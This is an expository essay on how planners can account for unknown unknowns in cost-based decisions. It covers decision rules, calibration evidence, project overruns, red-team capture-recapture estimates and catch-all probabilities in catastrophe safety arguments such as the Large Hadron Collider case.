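# Blind spots in planning: how unknown unknowns should enter a decision based on costs

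## What is a blind spot, and where does it enter a decision based on costs?

A blind spot in planning is something that matters to a decision but is missing or wrong in the planner's model without the planner knowing. The model is whatever the planner uses to predict what each option will cost, such as a computer simulation, a spreadsheet or a short list of pros and cons. Planners in government, engineering and business often use a cost-based decision rule. They estimate what each option would cost in every circumstance they can think of, weight those costs by probability, and choose the option with the lowest total, called its expected cost. The circumstances and their probabilities both come from the model, so the expected cost leaves out anything missing from the model.

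Many planners have seen plans go wrong for reasons nobody had listed, and they expect it to happen again, though they cannot say how. A common response is restraint: choosing the smaller, later or more reversible option, or doing nothing. Whether restraint makes sense depends on how planners account for this expectation when they compare costs.

### Four ways of not knowing

A woman is offered a job in a distant city by a firm that sometimes dismisses new staff within a year. If she knows from long records that it dismisses one in ten, she faces *risk*, where the outcome is uncertain but the probability is known. If one former manager puts the rate at 5% and another at 20%, and she is sure that one of them is right but doesn't know which, she faces *ambiguity*, which is uncertainty about which probability distribution is correct out of a set assumed to contain the right one. If both managers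 left before the firm changed hands, she may still use their figures for want of better ones while suspecting that neither fits any longer. If neither does, she faces *misspecification*, where none of the models she considers is correct. Now suppose the job involves night shifts that will ruin her health, and she never thought of that danger at all, rather than judging it small. This is *unawareness*, the state of not having conceived of some relevant possibilities, or of conceiving of them only coarsely.

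The example of the job-seeker who overlooks her health comes from *Beyond Uncertainty*, by the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson, who call the condition limited awareness. In their sense, a person is aware of a possibility only if she could factor it into the decision as things stand, without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. Limited awareness therefore includes lacking the relevant concepts, as early industrialists did when they could not have weighed a global greenhouse effect. It also includes absent-mindedness, as when the job-seeker could have thought about her health but didn't.

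The economist Frank Knight drew the oldest of these distinctions in 1921. Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, quote the passage in which he insisted that uncertainty is radically distinct from risk. He implied, but did not state, that a person facing uncertainty knows what the possible events are. The split into risk, ambiguity and misspecification goes back to *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification* by Hansen and Marinacci (2016). As Formenti (2026) restates it in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, a person facing ambiguity trusts that the truth lies in her set of candidate probabilities, while a person who fears misspecification does not.

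Ambiguity is a fairly mild kind of ignorance. The standard example is an urn that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference implies that the probability of black is below a third and the second that it is above a third, so no single probability fits both. Still, everyone offered these bets knows that the urn holds between 0 and 60 black balls. Formenti points out that people deciding about war, disease or the economy seldom have bounds like that.

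Unawareness goes further, because it concerns the list of possibilities itself. Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, starts from a set of "states of the world" that covers every contingency relevant to the decision. Savage distinguished the small world that a person has spelled out from the grand world that she has not, and unknown possibilities are the parts of the grand world that the small world omits. Formal work on misspecification does not address these omissions. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2020) describes decision makers who posit a set of models and fear that none of them is correct, but all the models in its framework assign probabilities to the same fixed set of states. The framework therefore allows for wrong probabilities but not for a missing state.

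Looser usage doesn't separate the two. Bocconi University's *When models are wrong*, an account of the same study for general readers, describes a misspecified model as one that lacks some of the variables needed to represent reality. The term "blind spot" covers both a wrong number and a missing entry, since either can spoil a comparison of costs. It does not cover every simplification. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues quote the statistician George Box, who accepted that all models are wrong and thought it "inappropriate to be concerned about mice when there are tigers abroad". The blind spots that belong in a decision are those large enough to change how the options compare.

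The best-known use of these terms was at a press briefing on 12 February 2002, when US Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld distinguished known unknowns from unknown unknowns, "the ones we don't know we don't know". American weapons developers had already used the phrases in the late 1960s, and by 1969 people in the industry had shortened "unknown unknowns" to "unk-unks". In the job example, dismissal is a known unknown, however poor the figures for it are. The damage from night shifts is an unknown unknown because the planner has not thought of it.

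Roy and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Grappling with Ignorance*, distinguish primary ignorance, which people do not notice in themselves, from recognised ignorance, in which they realise that they may be leaving out important outcomes. Only recognised ignorance can influence a planner's choice. Steele and Stefánsson argue that people learn to tell when they are likely to have missed something, even though they cannot list what they have not thought of. They can predict that their awareness will grow without predicting what they will become aware of.

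A decision table can leave out both outcomes and options. Steele and Stefánsson give an example based on a real episode from the 1920s, in which a conservationist wants to rid Australia of an invasive cactus, the prickly pear. She can release a moth that may eat the plant or go on uprooting it by hand. Her table has a row for each option and two columns, "the moth eats the pear" and "the moth does not". It lacks a column in which the moth eats native plants and becomes a pest itself. It also lacks rows for other options, such as a targeted chemical treatment. The table is incomplete even though, in the historical case, the moth wiped out the cactus and all went well. Some other species that Australians introduced to control pests turned out badly.

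### When is protection worth its price?

The simplest cost-based rule comes from meteorology. Someone has to decide whether to protect against an adverse event. Protection costs C whether or not the event happens. Without protection she loses L if it happens and nothing if it does not. Let p be the probability of the event. Going unprotected then costs pL on average, and protection is the cheaper choice when pL exceeds C, which is to say when

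p > C/L.

*The boy who cried wolf*, by Roulston and Smith, applies the cost-loss model to the old fable. C is the work the villagers leave undone when they run up the hill, and L is the part of the flock a wolf would take. Whether they should run depends on how probable a wolf is, not simply on whether the boy has been wrong before. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on a weather-forecasting system, traces the cost-loss model to work by Thompson in 1952 and Murphy in 1977. It applies the model across a range of ratios C/L, because some users should act on a slight chance of a storm and others only when one is nearly certain.

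Carter's *Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies* (1972) credits Thompson and Brier with showing in 1955 that the rule gives the lowest total expense over a long run of similar decisions. Carter applied it to 24-hour rain forecasts for Boston from April to September 1967. For most values of C/L, it gave the lowest expense of the strategies he compared, apart from the benchmark of perfect forecasts. He also noted that an operator with little capital, whom a run of early losses could ruin, may sensibly protect more often than the rule recommends and accept a higher average expense.

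Suppose a flood barrier would cost a householder $2,000 (C), and a flood would do $100,000 of damage (L). The threshold C/L is then 2%. She puts the chance that the river floods at 1%, so the expected damage is $1,000, and on these figures she should not buy the barrier. She then allows another 2% for water reaching the house in ways she has not listed. If the barrier would stop that water too, and the two risks do not overlap, the total chance of a flood is 3%. The expected damage rises to $3,000, which is more than the barrier costs, so she should buy it.

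Appeals to unknown dangers usually work this way, counting only half of the unknowns. The householder allowed for unforeseen causes of flooding but not for unforeseen costs of the barrier, which might, for example, trap rainwater against the foundations. If she also gives that kind of surprise a 2% chance and a cost of 100, the barrier costs 4 on average against 3 for going without, so going without is again the better choice. Any unforeseen side cost that averages more than 1 is enough to reverse the decision.

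Forecast users face a milder version of the problem. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) describes users who treat a stated probability as correct, so that a forecast of 10% leads everyone with a cost-loss ratio (C/L) below 10% to act. If the forecasts are unreliable, C/L is the wrong threshold for the stated probability, and users have to adjust it. Users of weather forecasts can do this from a record of past forecasts and outcomes, but a householder with one house and one barrier has no such record for causes she has never thought of.

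### The general rule

A fair comparison has to let the unforeseen touch both options. Call the options acting and holding back. If the model is sound, let acting cost A and holding back cost H, both as expected costs. The model's net gain from acting is then G = H − A. If the model has failed, in the sense that it omits or misstates something decisive, let the average costs be A′ and H′. The *blind-spot cost difference* is D = A′ − H′, or how much more acting costs than holding back, on average, given that the model has failed. Let q, the *blind-spot weight*, be the probability that it has failed. Acting has the lower expected cost when

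(1 − q)A + qA′ < (1 − q)H + qH′.

Moving the terms with q to one side and the rest to the other gives

(1 − q)G > qD.

On the left stands the gain that the model promises, discounted by the chance that the model is sound. On the right stands the extra cost of acting in the cases where it is not. When G and D are both positive there is a break-even weight, at which the two sides are equal:

q* = G/(G + D).

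The planner should act if q is below q* and hold back if it is above. q* depends only on the ratio of D to G. If D, the extra cost of acting under a failed model, equals G, the gain from acting under a sound one, q* is 50%, and even severe doubt about the model does not change the decision unless q exceeds 50%. If D is nine times G, q* falls to 10%, and if D is 99 times G, it falls to 1%.

The absolute size of an unforeseen disaster does not appear in the rule. A recession that adds $40 million to a firm's costs whether or not it expands raises A′ and H′ by the same amount and leaves D unchanged. If D is zero, the condition reduces to G > 0 for any q below 100%, so the blind spot does not affect the decision, and the planner should follow the model even knowing that it may be badly wrong. If D is negative, holding back costs more than acting when the model fails, so doubt about the model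 is a reason to act.

It is easy to forget that D can be negative, because people often use "unforeseen" to mean "unforeseen harm". Steele and Stefánsson give the example of Iceland's first hydropower plant, built in 1904. Some people thought imported coal was a workable alternative, and nobody considered the climate, which turned out to be one of the best reasons for building the plant. D is also negative in the householder's first calculation. With the barrier as the action, the listed risk alone gives G = −1. If she thinks only of unlisted floods that the barrier would stop, D = 2 − 100 = −98. Because both numbers are negative, the formula for q* still gives the break-even point, but the barrier is now worth building when q is *above* 1/99, or about 1%. Her 2% was enough because she had assumed in advance that D was negative. The evidence on which sign D usually has is disputed.

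Roy and Zeckhauser stress that surprises can be good or bad. They measure how much ignorance matters in a situation by multiplying the likelihood of consequential surprises by their expected magnitude, with good and bad surprises of the same size weighted equally. This is a sensible way to decide how much thought a choice deserves, but it cannot settle which option to take, because it ignores the sign of the surprises, and large surprises in both directions may leave D at zero.

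The rule depends on two conditions. First, the chance q must be the same whichever option the planner takes. It can be if she describes the failure as a fact about the world that holds either way, such as "the neighbours would retaliate if we expanded". The retaliation itself happens only if she expands, and its cost belongs in A′. Second, she must be able to estimate q and D at least roughly. Hansen and Marinacci warn that someone who allows for too many ways in which a model could be wrong may find little of value to say about the decision. That warning still applies when the rule reduces all those ways to two numbers, because the planner may be unable to estimate them. If she can't, she will need a rule that works without trusted probabilities.

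### A dam

A water utility has to decide whether to build a dam now, build it in stages, or wait. The costs below are invented. They are in millions of dollars and include construction, shortages and the value of the water supplied.

| Option | As modelled | Building backfires: an upstream neighbour reacts | Waiting backfires: an unforeseen drought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 10 | 70 | 5 |
| Build in stages | 13 | 30 | 10 |
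| Wait | 16 | 16 | 29 |

Of the three columns, the planner sees only the one headed "as modelled". In the middle column, if the utility builds the dam, the authority upstream treats it as a threat to its own supply and diverts the river, so the utility pays for a reservoir it cannot fill. Waiting gives the authority no reason to react, so it still costs 16, as modelled. In the right-hand column, there is a drought unlike any in the utility's rainfall records. Stored water is then worth more than anyone had expected, so building now costs only 5, while waiting costs 29.

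On the planner's own figures, building now costs 10 and waiting costs 16, so building is better by G = 16 − 10 = 6. Suppose the model can fail only by missing the neighbour's reaction, which would raise the cost of building to 70. Building would then be worse than waiting by D = 70 − 16 = 54. The break-even weight is 6/(6 + 54), or 10%. At that weight, the expected cost of building is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 70 = 16, the same as waiting. Under this assumption, a planner who thinks there is more than a 10% chance that her model is missing something decisive should not build now.

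If the neighbour's reaction and the drought are equally likely once the model has failed, building costs 37.5 on average in the failed cases and waiting costs 22.5. D drops to 15, and the break-even weight rises to 6/21, about 29%. The utility can now be almost three times as doubtful about its model before waiting becomes the better choice. If the drought is the only possible failure, D is −24 and building is better however much the utility doubts its model. D is zero when the neighbour accounts for 4 in every 13 failures, about 31%, and the planner can then ignore her blind spots in choosing between these two options, however many she has.

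A 15% weight on the model having missed something thus supports waiting if all the surprises come from the neighbour, but building if half of them are droughts. A planner who says only that her model may be wrong has given a reason to look for q and D, but no reason yet to prefer either option. The staged dam adds another option. It costs 3 more than building now if the model is right and 40 less if the neighbour reacts. The planner's own table shows only the extra 3, so she can't tell from it what the staged dam would save.

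## How often do careful planners miss something that matters?

In the dam example, the threshold for waiting was a 10% or 29% chance of a decisive omission (q), depending on which surprises were possible. To estimate q for real planners, we would need a long list of plans, with a record of what each left out and whether including it would have changed the choice. Planners seldom keep such records, so the nearest substitute is a set of forecasts with stated margins of error, where we can count how often the actual outcome fell outside the margin.

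### Error bars against later values

Physicists report a measured constant with an error bar, a range meant to allow for anything that might have thrown the measurement off. Decades later, better instruments give a value precise enough to check that range. In *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, Henrion and Fischhoff (1986) counted how often the later value fell outside the range that should have contained it 98% of the time. This share, called the surprise index, should be 2%. It was 7% for 306 estimates of particle properties. In seven other sets of 14 to 40 estimates each, it ranged from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%.

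The US Climate Change Science Program gives the speed of light as an example in its draft review *Cognitive Challenges in Estimating Uncertainty* (2008). For about 25 years in the early twentieth century, the error bar on the recommended value excluded the value physicists accept today. That bar covered only one standard deviation, so even a sound one would miss about a third of the time, and successive recommendations probably shared the same mistake. The Particle Data Group, which publishes the standard tables of particle properties, however, sees its own history as mostly a dull progression towards greater precision around the early values. The blog post *Scientific progress goes zig-zag* (2016) quotes this view and disputes it.

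Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, tested error bars without knowing the true values. He collected about 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities, compared pairs of measurements of the same quantity, and divided each difference by the pair's combined uncertainty. The first row of the table shows the results expected if the stated uncertainties were accurate and errors followed the normal bell curve.

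| Measurements | Pairs more than 2 uncertainties apart | Pairs more than 5 apart |
|---|---|---|
| Expected | 4.6% | 0.00006% |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% |
| Medical research | 18% | 2.0% |
| Seven physical constants | 22% | 7.8% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% |

One of Bailey's examples is an unknown unknown in the strict sense. For five years, physicists at the Large Electron–Positron collider near Geneva measured the mass of a particle, the Z boson, without considering that local trains might affect their measurements. Then better monitoring showed odd variations in the accelerator's magnetic field. After a long investigation, they traced the variations to current leaking from an electric railway and flowing through the collider's vacuum pipe.

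The worst figures come from comparisons in which several laboratories measure the same sample and none knows what answer to expect. When researchers do have an answer in mind, they tend to look for mistakes before publishing an odd result, so fewer odd results appear. Expectation can hide errors altogether. According to *A selected history of expectation bias in physics*, Henrion and Fischhoff found one constant whose error bars were not too small, a ratio of two standards of electrical resistance. Experimenters knew the ratio should equal one, and they seem to have steered their results towards it. Close agreement among forecasters is therefore weak evidence that they have left nothing out.

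Forecasts of social and economic quantities do no better. Shlyakhter (1994), in *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models*, checked US energy projections for 1990 made in 1983, 1985 and 1987. He treated half the gap between the high and low projections as one standard deviation. Just over a quarter of the projections missed by more than 100 standard deviations. He excluded them because he reasoned that uncertainty about the model's inputs could not explain them. They are the most interesting cases for a study of blind spots, although some may reflect a very narrow range more than a large error. Even among the rest, large misses were far more common than a bell curve would predict.

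During the COVID-19 pandemic, experts gave ranges that they thought were 75% likely to contain the year-end numbers of deaths and infections. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* reports that fewer than half of the outcomes fell inside these ranges, and that laypeople did worse. The pandemic was more severe than most experts had predicted, whereas the 2014 Ebola outbreak was milder than predicted. The energy forecasts that Shlyakhter studied were also too high about as often as too low. Such overconfidence is a reason to raise q, but it doesn't show whether the surprises favour acting or holding back.

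A surprise index also differs from q. A range can be too narrow because someone misjudged a known source of error, even if nothing was missing from the list. Most misses also wouldn't change a decision, since few plans depend on the fourth decimal place of a constant. Projects provide better evidence about errors that would change a decision.

### Shuttle flights and large dams

NASA officially estimated that the Space Shuttle would fail catastrophically once in 100,000 launches, according to Plous's *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*. Challenger exploded on the programme's 25th mission. By the official estimate, the chance of a loss within 25 flights was about 1 in 4,000. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped to investigate the accident, found that some NASA engineers put the risk at nearer one in 100 per launch. In all, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights. Towards the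 end of the programme, its analysts used what they had learned since to reassess the early flights, and put the risk on those flights at roughly one in ten.

So people inside the agency knew part of what the official figure left out. But writers retell the Challenger story because it ended badly, and we can't calculate a failure rate from a collection of such stories. To do that, we need data on every project of a given type, including those that went well.

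Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, has worked with colleagues to compare the estimated and actual costs of such projects. Their 2002 study of 258 transport projects found that costs exceeded the estimate in about nine out of ten cases, by 28% on average. In a 2014 study of 245 large dams, about three in four went over budget. The average overrun was 96%, far above the median of 27%, because a minority of dams had enormous overruns.

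Suppose that construction accounts for 8 of the 10 that the water utility expects building now to cost. The median overrun of 27% would add about 2, so building would cost about 12, still less than the 16 for waiting. Building would cost more than waiting only if construction ran over by more than 75%. The share of dams that ran over by that much is therefore the one relevant to q. Three dams in four ran over, but fewer than half can have run over by more than 75%, since the median was much lower.

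Some overruns may result from deliberately low estimates. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues concluded in 2002 that promoters had often understated costs on purpose to win approval. A council that relies on such an estimate has a blind spot, even though the promoter knows the figure is too low.

### Why omissions go unnoticed

Unnoticed ignorance is hard to study in a laboratory because merely mentioning that something might be missing alerts the subjects, as Roy and Zeckhauser observe in *Ignorance*. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein avoided this problem in 1978 by removing items from a list and checking whether anyone noticed. They showed people a fault tree, a branching diagram of reasons a car might fail to start, and asked how often each branch would be the cause. The full tree had branches such as the battery, the fuel system and the ignition, and ended with "all other problems".

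People who saw the full tree gave about 8% to "all other problems". A second group saw a tree without three of the main branches, including the ignition system. Judging by the first group's answers, the second group should have given "all other problems" about 47%, because it now included the missing causes. They gave it 14%. They added only 6 of the 39 hidden percentage points to this category and spread the rest over the branches they could see. Professional mechanics also underestimated what was missing. Some people may have thought of a missing cause but counted it under a visible branch, such as a faulty starter under "battery". Even so, the experiment suggests that a planner who adds a line for "everything else" will probably give it too little.

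Learning about such results helps less than one might hope. The bias blind spot, which the psychologist Emily Pronin studies, is narrower than a blind spot in planning: it is the tendency to see biases in others more readily than in oneself. In studies she published with Daniel Lin and Lee Ross in 2002, participants rated themselves less prone to a range of biases than the average American. Her explanation is that people judge others by what they do but judge themselves by introspection, which reveals little of their bias. Disagreement makes this worse, since people tend to think their own judgements less biased than their opponents', as the review *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* notes. A planner who asks herself whether she has overlooked anything is therefore likely to conclude that she hasn't, so she needs a way to estimate q that does not rely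 on how confident she feels.

### The failure rate of similar plans

The simplest estimate of q is the share of similar past plans that failed because of something the planners left out. Those similar plans are called a reference class. Just telling people a failure rate can reduce their mistakes. In one of the experiments in *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (2008), volunteers built a spreadsheet from a word problem, and half of them were first told what percentage of earlier volunteers had got it wrong. The warning modestly reduced overconfidence and errors.

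The hard part is deciding which cases count as similar. The utility could use all large dams, dams on shared rivers, or its own past projects. A narrow class resembles the new dam more closely but may contain only four or five cases, and one failure in four cases is consistent with almost any value of q.

Astronomers disagree about the Hubble constant, which measures how fast the universe is expanding. Two ways of measuring it gave results 4.4 standard errors apart, a gap that would almost never arise by chance if the error bars were right. In *Underestimation of Hubble constant error bars*, López-Corredoira (2024) examined 163 values published between 1976 and 2019 and found that 11.7% lay more than three standard errors from the average, compared with the 0.27% a bell curve predicts. He argues that, given this record, a gap of 4.4 is only as surprising as a gap of 2.1 would be if error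 bars were sound, or about 1 chance in 28. He rejects the reply that astronomers now know why the old error bars were too small and have corrected the faults, because earlier specialists were just as sure of their own error bars. His estimate applies only if today's astronomers overlook things as often as their predecessors did, which his count cannot show. Many of the 163 values also share data, so they represent fewer than 163 independent cases.

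Evidence on whether planners improve is mixed. Shlyakhter found that errors in successive measurements of the neutron's lifetime shrank over the years, but the error bars shrank too, so the truth lay as far outside them, relative to their size, as before. Bailey found far fewer extreme disagreements among six experienced national laboratories when they compared physical standards such as length and mass, but the same laboratories showed no such advantage in chemical analysis. The old failure rate is probably a fair guide for a planner who seldom learns how her plans turned out, but too high for one who gets frequent, exact feedback.

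A record can also lack the failures that matter most. When Shlyakhter tested United Nations population projections for 164 countries, he set aside 31 with extreme errors, which had causes such as unexpected migration, so a failure rate based on the other 133 is too low. Planning records also mostly cover failures that came from acting. A utility's files will show what went wrong with the dams it built, but they have no entry for a dam it should have built and didn't. Roy and Zeckhauser add that people who take precautions against a surprise usually cannot tell whether the precautions had any effect.

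### Surprises of a new kind

A failure rate includes kinds of surprise that have happened before and kinds that nobody has seen. A planner can look up the known kinds and add them to her table. To estimate how much of the rate comes from new kinds, she can use a method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking German codes in the Second World War, and that Good published in 1953.

Suppose the utility has a file of 50 surprises from past projects, sorted into kinds, and 15 of them are the only one of their kind. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind is 15/50, or 30%. The estimate treats the next surprise like one drawn at random from the file, which has a 15 in 50 chance of being a different kind from the other 49. If surprises decide the outcome of one plan in five, the weight for new kinds is 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%.

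That is below both of the dam's thresholds, which seems to favour building. But the other 14% belongs to kinds already on file, so the planner now has to give them probabilities and costs in the column headed "as modelled". If upstream authorities have diverted rivers before, adding diversion to that column could be enough to make waiting the cheaper option, even counting only the listed possibilities.

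The estimate depends heavily on how the surprises in the file are sorted. It is 100% if each surprise is treated as unique, since the file then has 50 kinds with one case each, and zero if they are sorted into "trouble with nature" and "trouble with people". Roy and Zeckhauser lean towards the first view, since they hold that truly amazing developments do not repeat and that a second appearance would be predictable. For the planner's purposes, two surprises can be treated as the same kind if a plan that allowed for one would also have coped with the other.

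Fifty cases is also a small sample, so the 30% could easily be off by ten percentage points. The method assumes that the next surprise will come from the same source as those on file, which is doubtful for rainfall in a changing climate. The file holds only the surprises that somebody noticed and wrote down, so it may never include a kind that staff usually mistake for bad luck.

### How often further thought changes the answer

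A planner with no file can still track how her estimates change as she thinks. Ben West's *Unawareness as a computational constraint* (2026) takes this idea from chess programs. Stockfish, the leading one, searches a position in rounds, each deeper than the last, and decides when to stop partly by how often its best move has changed. In West's example, the best move switches from a knight move to a bishop move in the 16th round, so the program extends the search. The knight move returns to the top in the 18th round, and the program plays it after it has stayed there for three rounds.

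For planning, let v be the current estimate of how much better the leading option is. Let R be the expected square of the distance by which v will still move if the planner goes on thinking. West assumes that a rational planner cannot predict the direction of that movement, because if she could, she would revise v at once. The chance that unlimited further thought would reverse the ranking is then at most

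1/(1 + v²/R).

This is Cantelli's inequality, which holds whatever the shape of the distribution. In the dam example, v is 6. If the planner expects her estimate to move by about 3 more (√R = 3), the chance of a reversal is at most 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. If she expects it to move by 6, the limit is 50%. The limit is 10% or lower only if √R is no more than 2.

She has to estimate R from how much v has moved so far. If successive rounds of thought changed v by 5, then 2, then 0.5, she may expect little further change, but a large late change is a reason to raise R and keep thinking. West's key assumption is that people tend to consider the most important points first, as judged by their own model. He grants that the resulting limit may not be small, and that a planner who finds a new decisive consideration every day has no grounds for confidence. DiGiovanni, whom West is answering, concludes that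 each reversal is evidence of others still to come, and that the planner should suspend judgement.

In the comments on West's essay, Pedro Afonso objects that chess programs' estimates are reliable because the programs have learned from huge numbers of similar positions, and real decisions offer nothing comparable. West replies that the inequality doesn't depend on such experience, but accepts that the estimate of R does. Another weakness is that estimates also stop changing when a planner runs out of ideas, which looks the same to the planner as having considered everything. The assumption about direction can also fail, for example if the leading option is ahead partly because its cost has been underestimated.

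The method also covers only conclusions that the planner could reach from facts she already has. The utility knows that the river is shared and that the authority upstream depends on it, so with more thought it might well foresee the neighbour's reaction. But thinking about the existing rainfall records will not reveal a drought unlike any of them. West's limit applies only to omissions like the neighbour's reaction, while q has to cover both kinds.

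### Premortems, red teams and training

Planners can also try to lower q. In a premortem, a technique that the psychologist Gary Klein made popular, a team imagines that its plan has failed and each member writes down why. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins tested it in 2010 on students assessing a plan for a flu epidemic. The premortem reduced their confidence in the plan more than listing its drawbacks did. The study could not show whether it also made them more accurate, because nobody carried out the plan and the imagined reasons could not be checked against real ones. In *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts*, a study of risks to bays in New Zealand, experts gave wider ranges after a workshop than before it. Wider ranges are an improvement if the old ones were too narrow, but the comparison does not test them against what happened.

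Calibration training aims to make people's stated probabilities match how often they are right. A contributor to a December 2025 blog discussion, *an idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges*, doubts that any mathematical correction will work consistently and recommends psychological remedies, several of which change how the question is asked. Winman, Hansson and Juslin found in 2004 that people are less overconfident when they judge how likely a given range is than when they produce a range themselves. In 2010, Haran, Moore and Morewedge got better ranges by first asking people to spread their probability over every possible value. These techniques improve the numbers for possibilities the planner has already considered, but they do not identify possibilities the planner has missed.

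Two red teams, groups whose job is to attack the plan, can estimate how many flaws they have both missed. Suppose they work separately, and one finds 10 flaws and the other 8, with 4 on both lists. The second team found 4 of the first team's 10, which suggests that it catches about 40% of all the flaws. Its 8 flaws would then be 40% of a total of about 20. The teams have found 14 between them, so about 6 remain. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, and software inspectors have used the method to estimate undiscovered bugs. The method assumes that the teams search independently and that all flaws are about equally easy to find. If the teams share a background, their lists will overlap more and the estimate of what remains will be too low.

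Disagreement between independent models provides similar information. Hatfield (2022), in *Quantification of Unknown Unknowns in Astronomy and Physics*, compared two statistical methods that use such disagreement to estimate how far to distrust each source. In his case studies, the central uncertainty typically about doubled, and the probability of extreme values rose by many orders of magnitude. One method estimates the chance that any given source is sound, which Hatfield limited to between 5% and 95%. He calls these limits semi-arbitrary, and they can affect the answer considerably when there are only two or three sources. He also warns that the methods can fail if the sources share an error. For example, if two consultants both rely on the utility's rainfall records, an error in those records could make both wrong about drought even though they agree closely.

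## Can unforeseen possibilities be given a probability and a cost?

A planner can use a failure rate or a pair of red teams to get a rough value for q, the chance that her model has missed something decisive. To use q, she must also say what each option would cost in circumstances she cannot describe. Bayesians hold that a rational person gives every uncertain matter a probability and revises it as evidence comes in, and many of them think the planner can treat the unforeseen in the same way. She adds a *catch-all* column to her table, headed "something I have not thought of", and gives it a probability and a cost for each option, as she did for the other columns. The arithmetic then works as it did for the dam, but the numbers are hard to justify.

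### A calculated risk of one in a billion

The best-known use of a catch-all concerns safety reports on possible catastrophes. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write X for the catastrophe and A for the claim that the report's argument is sound. A report that puts the risk at one in a billion gives P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. The reader wants P(X), the probability of catastrophe all told, which is

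P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

Suppose that one in a thousand arguments that look as careful as this one has a serious flaw, and that if this one is flawed, the probability of a catastrophe is one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw then contributes 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, to the total risk. The possibility that the argument is sound contributes only about one in a billion. The total is roughly a thousand times the reported risk, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed. If the physicists refined their calculation and got one in a trillion, the total would hardly change.

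Assuming that only one argument in a thousand is flawed may be too optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical papers, of which journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000. The study estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Journals retract a paper only when somebody notices a grave flaw, so serious flaws are probably more common than these rates suggest.

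An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which heats the planet from within. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 had the right theory, but their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. They expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. If a report's theory, model and calculations each have a 99% chance of being right, given that the earlier ones are right, the report has a 97% chance of being right overall.

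Ord and colleagues applied the formula to the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. Critics feared that its collisions might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, or "strange matter" that would convert ordinary matter into more of itself. Physicists pointed out that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time, and the Moon and stars have survived them.

A version of that answer had already supported the safety case for an earlier American accelerator. One analysis put the risk from strange matter below 2 in a billion per year, using an argument of about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk. The safety case did contain a flaw. After the machine had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that nobody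 would be alive to observe the Earth's destruction, so its survival was weaker evidence than it seemed. Their own estimate, which allowed for this, was still below one in a trillion per year, so a flaw in a safety argument does not necessarily mean that there is any danger.

The physicists Giddings and Mangano gave three arguments that black holes made by the new collider would be harmless, each meant to hold if the previous one failed. The black holes should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they could be dangerous only if they lost their electric charge quickly, which known physics makes unlikely. If they did lose it quickly, either they would grow too slowly to matter, or cosmic rays would already have made black holes that destroyed dense stars astronomers can still see. Backup arguments like these reduce P(not A) if they don't share a mistake. Giddings and Mangano's paper gave no probability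 of disaster, but according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano spoke at an Oxford conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No track record of human reasoning could justify that much confidence that the arguments are sound.

Ord and colleagues then worked backwards from an acceptable risk. Destroying the Earth would have killed at least 6.5 billion people, so if society would accept no more than 1,000 expected deaths, P(X) had to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the chance of a flaw was only 1 in 10,000, the probability of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15%. They argued that nobody had given a reason to think it was that low, though they did not claim it was higher, and that the safety report should therefore not be treated as final. The collider's years of safe operation since then don't settle the dispute, because a one-in-a-million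 risk would almost certainly have left the Earth unharmed too.

### The probability of disaster if the argument fails

The formula is a theorem of probability, so the dispute is about the values put into it. Error rates give some guide to P(not A), but for the collider, Ord and colleagues concede that "we really have very little idea" what value to give P(X|not A).

A blog post, *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, suggests that P(X|not A) is whatever the reader would believe without the argument. Suppose a statistical model gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning an election. If the model is worthless, the reader should put the chance at 50%, assuming she knows nothing else. A 1% chance that the model is worthless therefore leaves the other candidate with about a 0.5% chance. The same reasoning explains why she doesn't need to raise the chance that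 Bob wins a lottery with a billion players. She would have believed one in a billion anyway, and a rigged lottery is no more likely to favor Bob than anyone else.

Sometimes that starting point comes from a record of similar cases. Suppose engineers calculate that a dam has a 1 in 10 million chance of collapsing in a given year, that one such calculation in 100 is seriously flawed, and that one dam in 10,000 collapses each year. If the calculation is flawed, the planner can use the rate for dams in general. The risk is then about 1 in 10 million plus 1/100 × 1/10,000, or roughly 1.1 in a million. She can defend every number in that sum. The collider's critics and defenders had no agreed figure to use because there was no record of similar cases.

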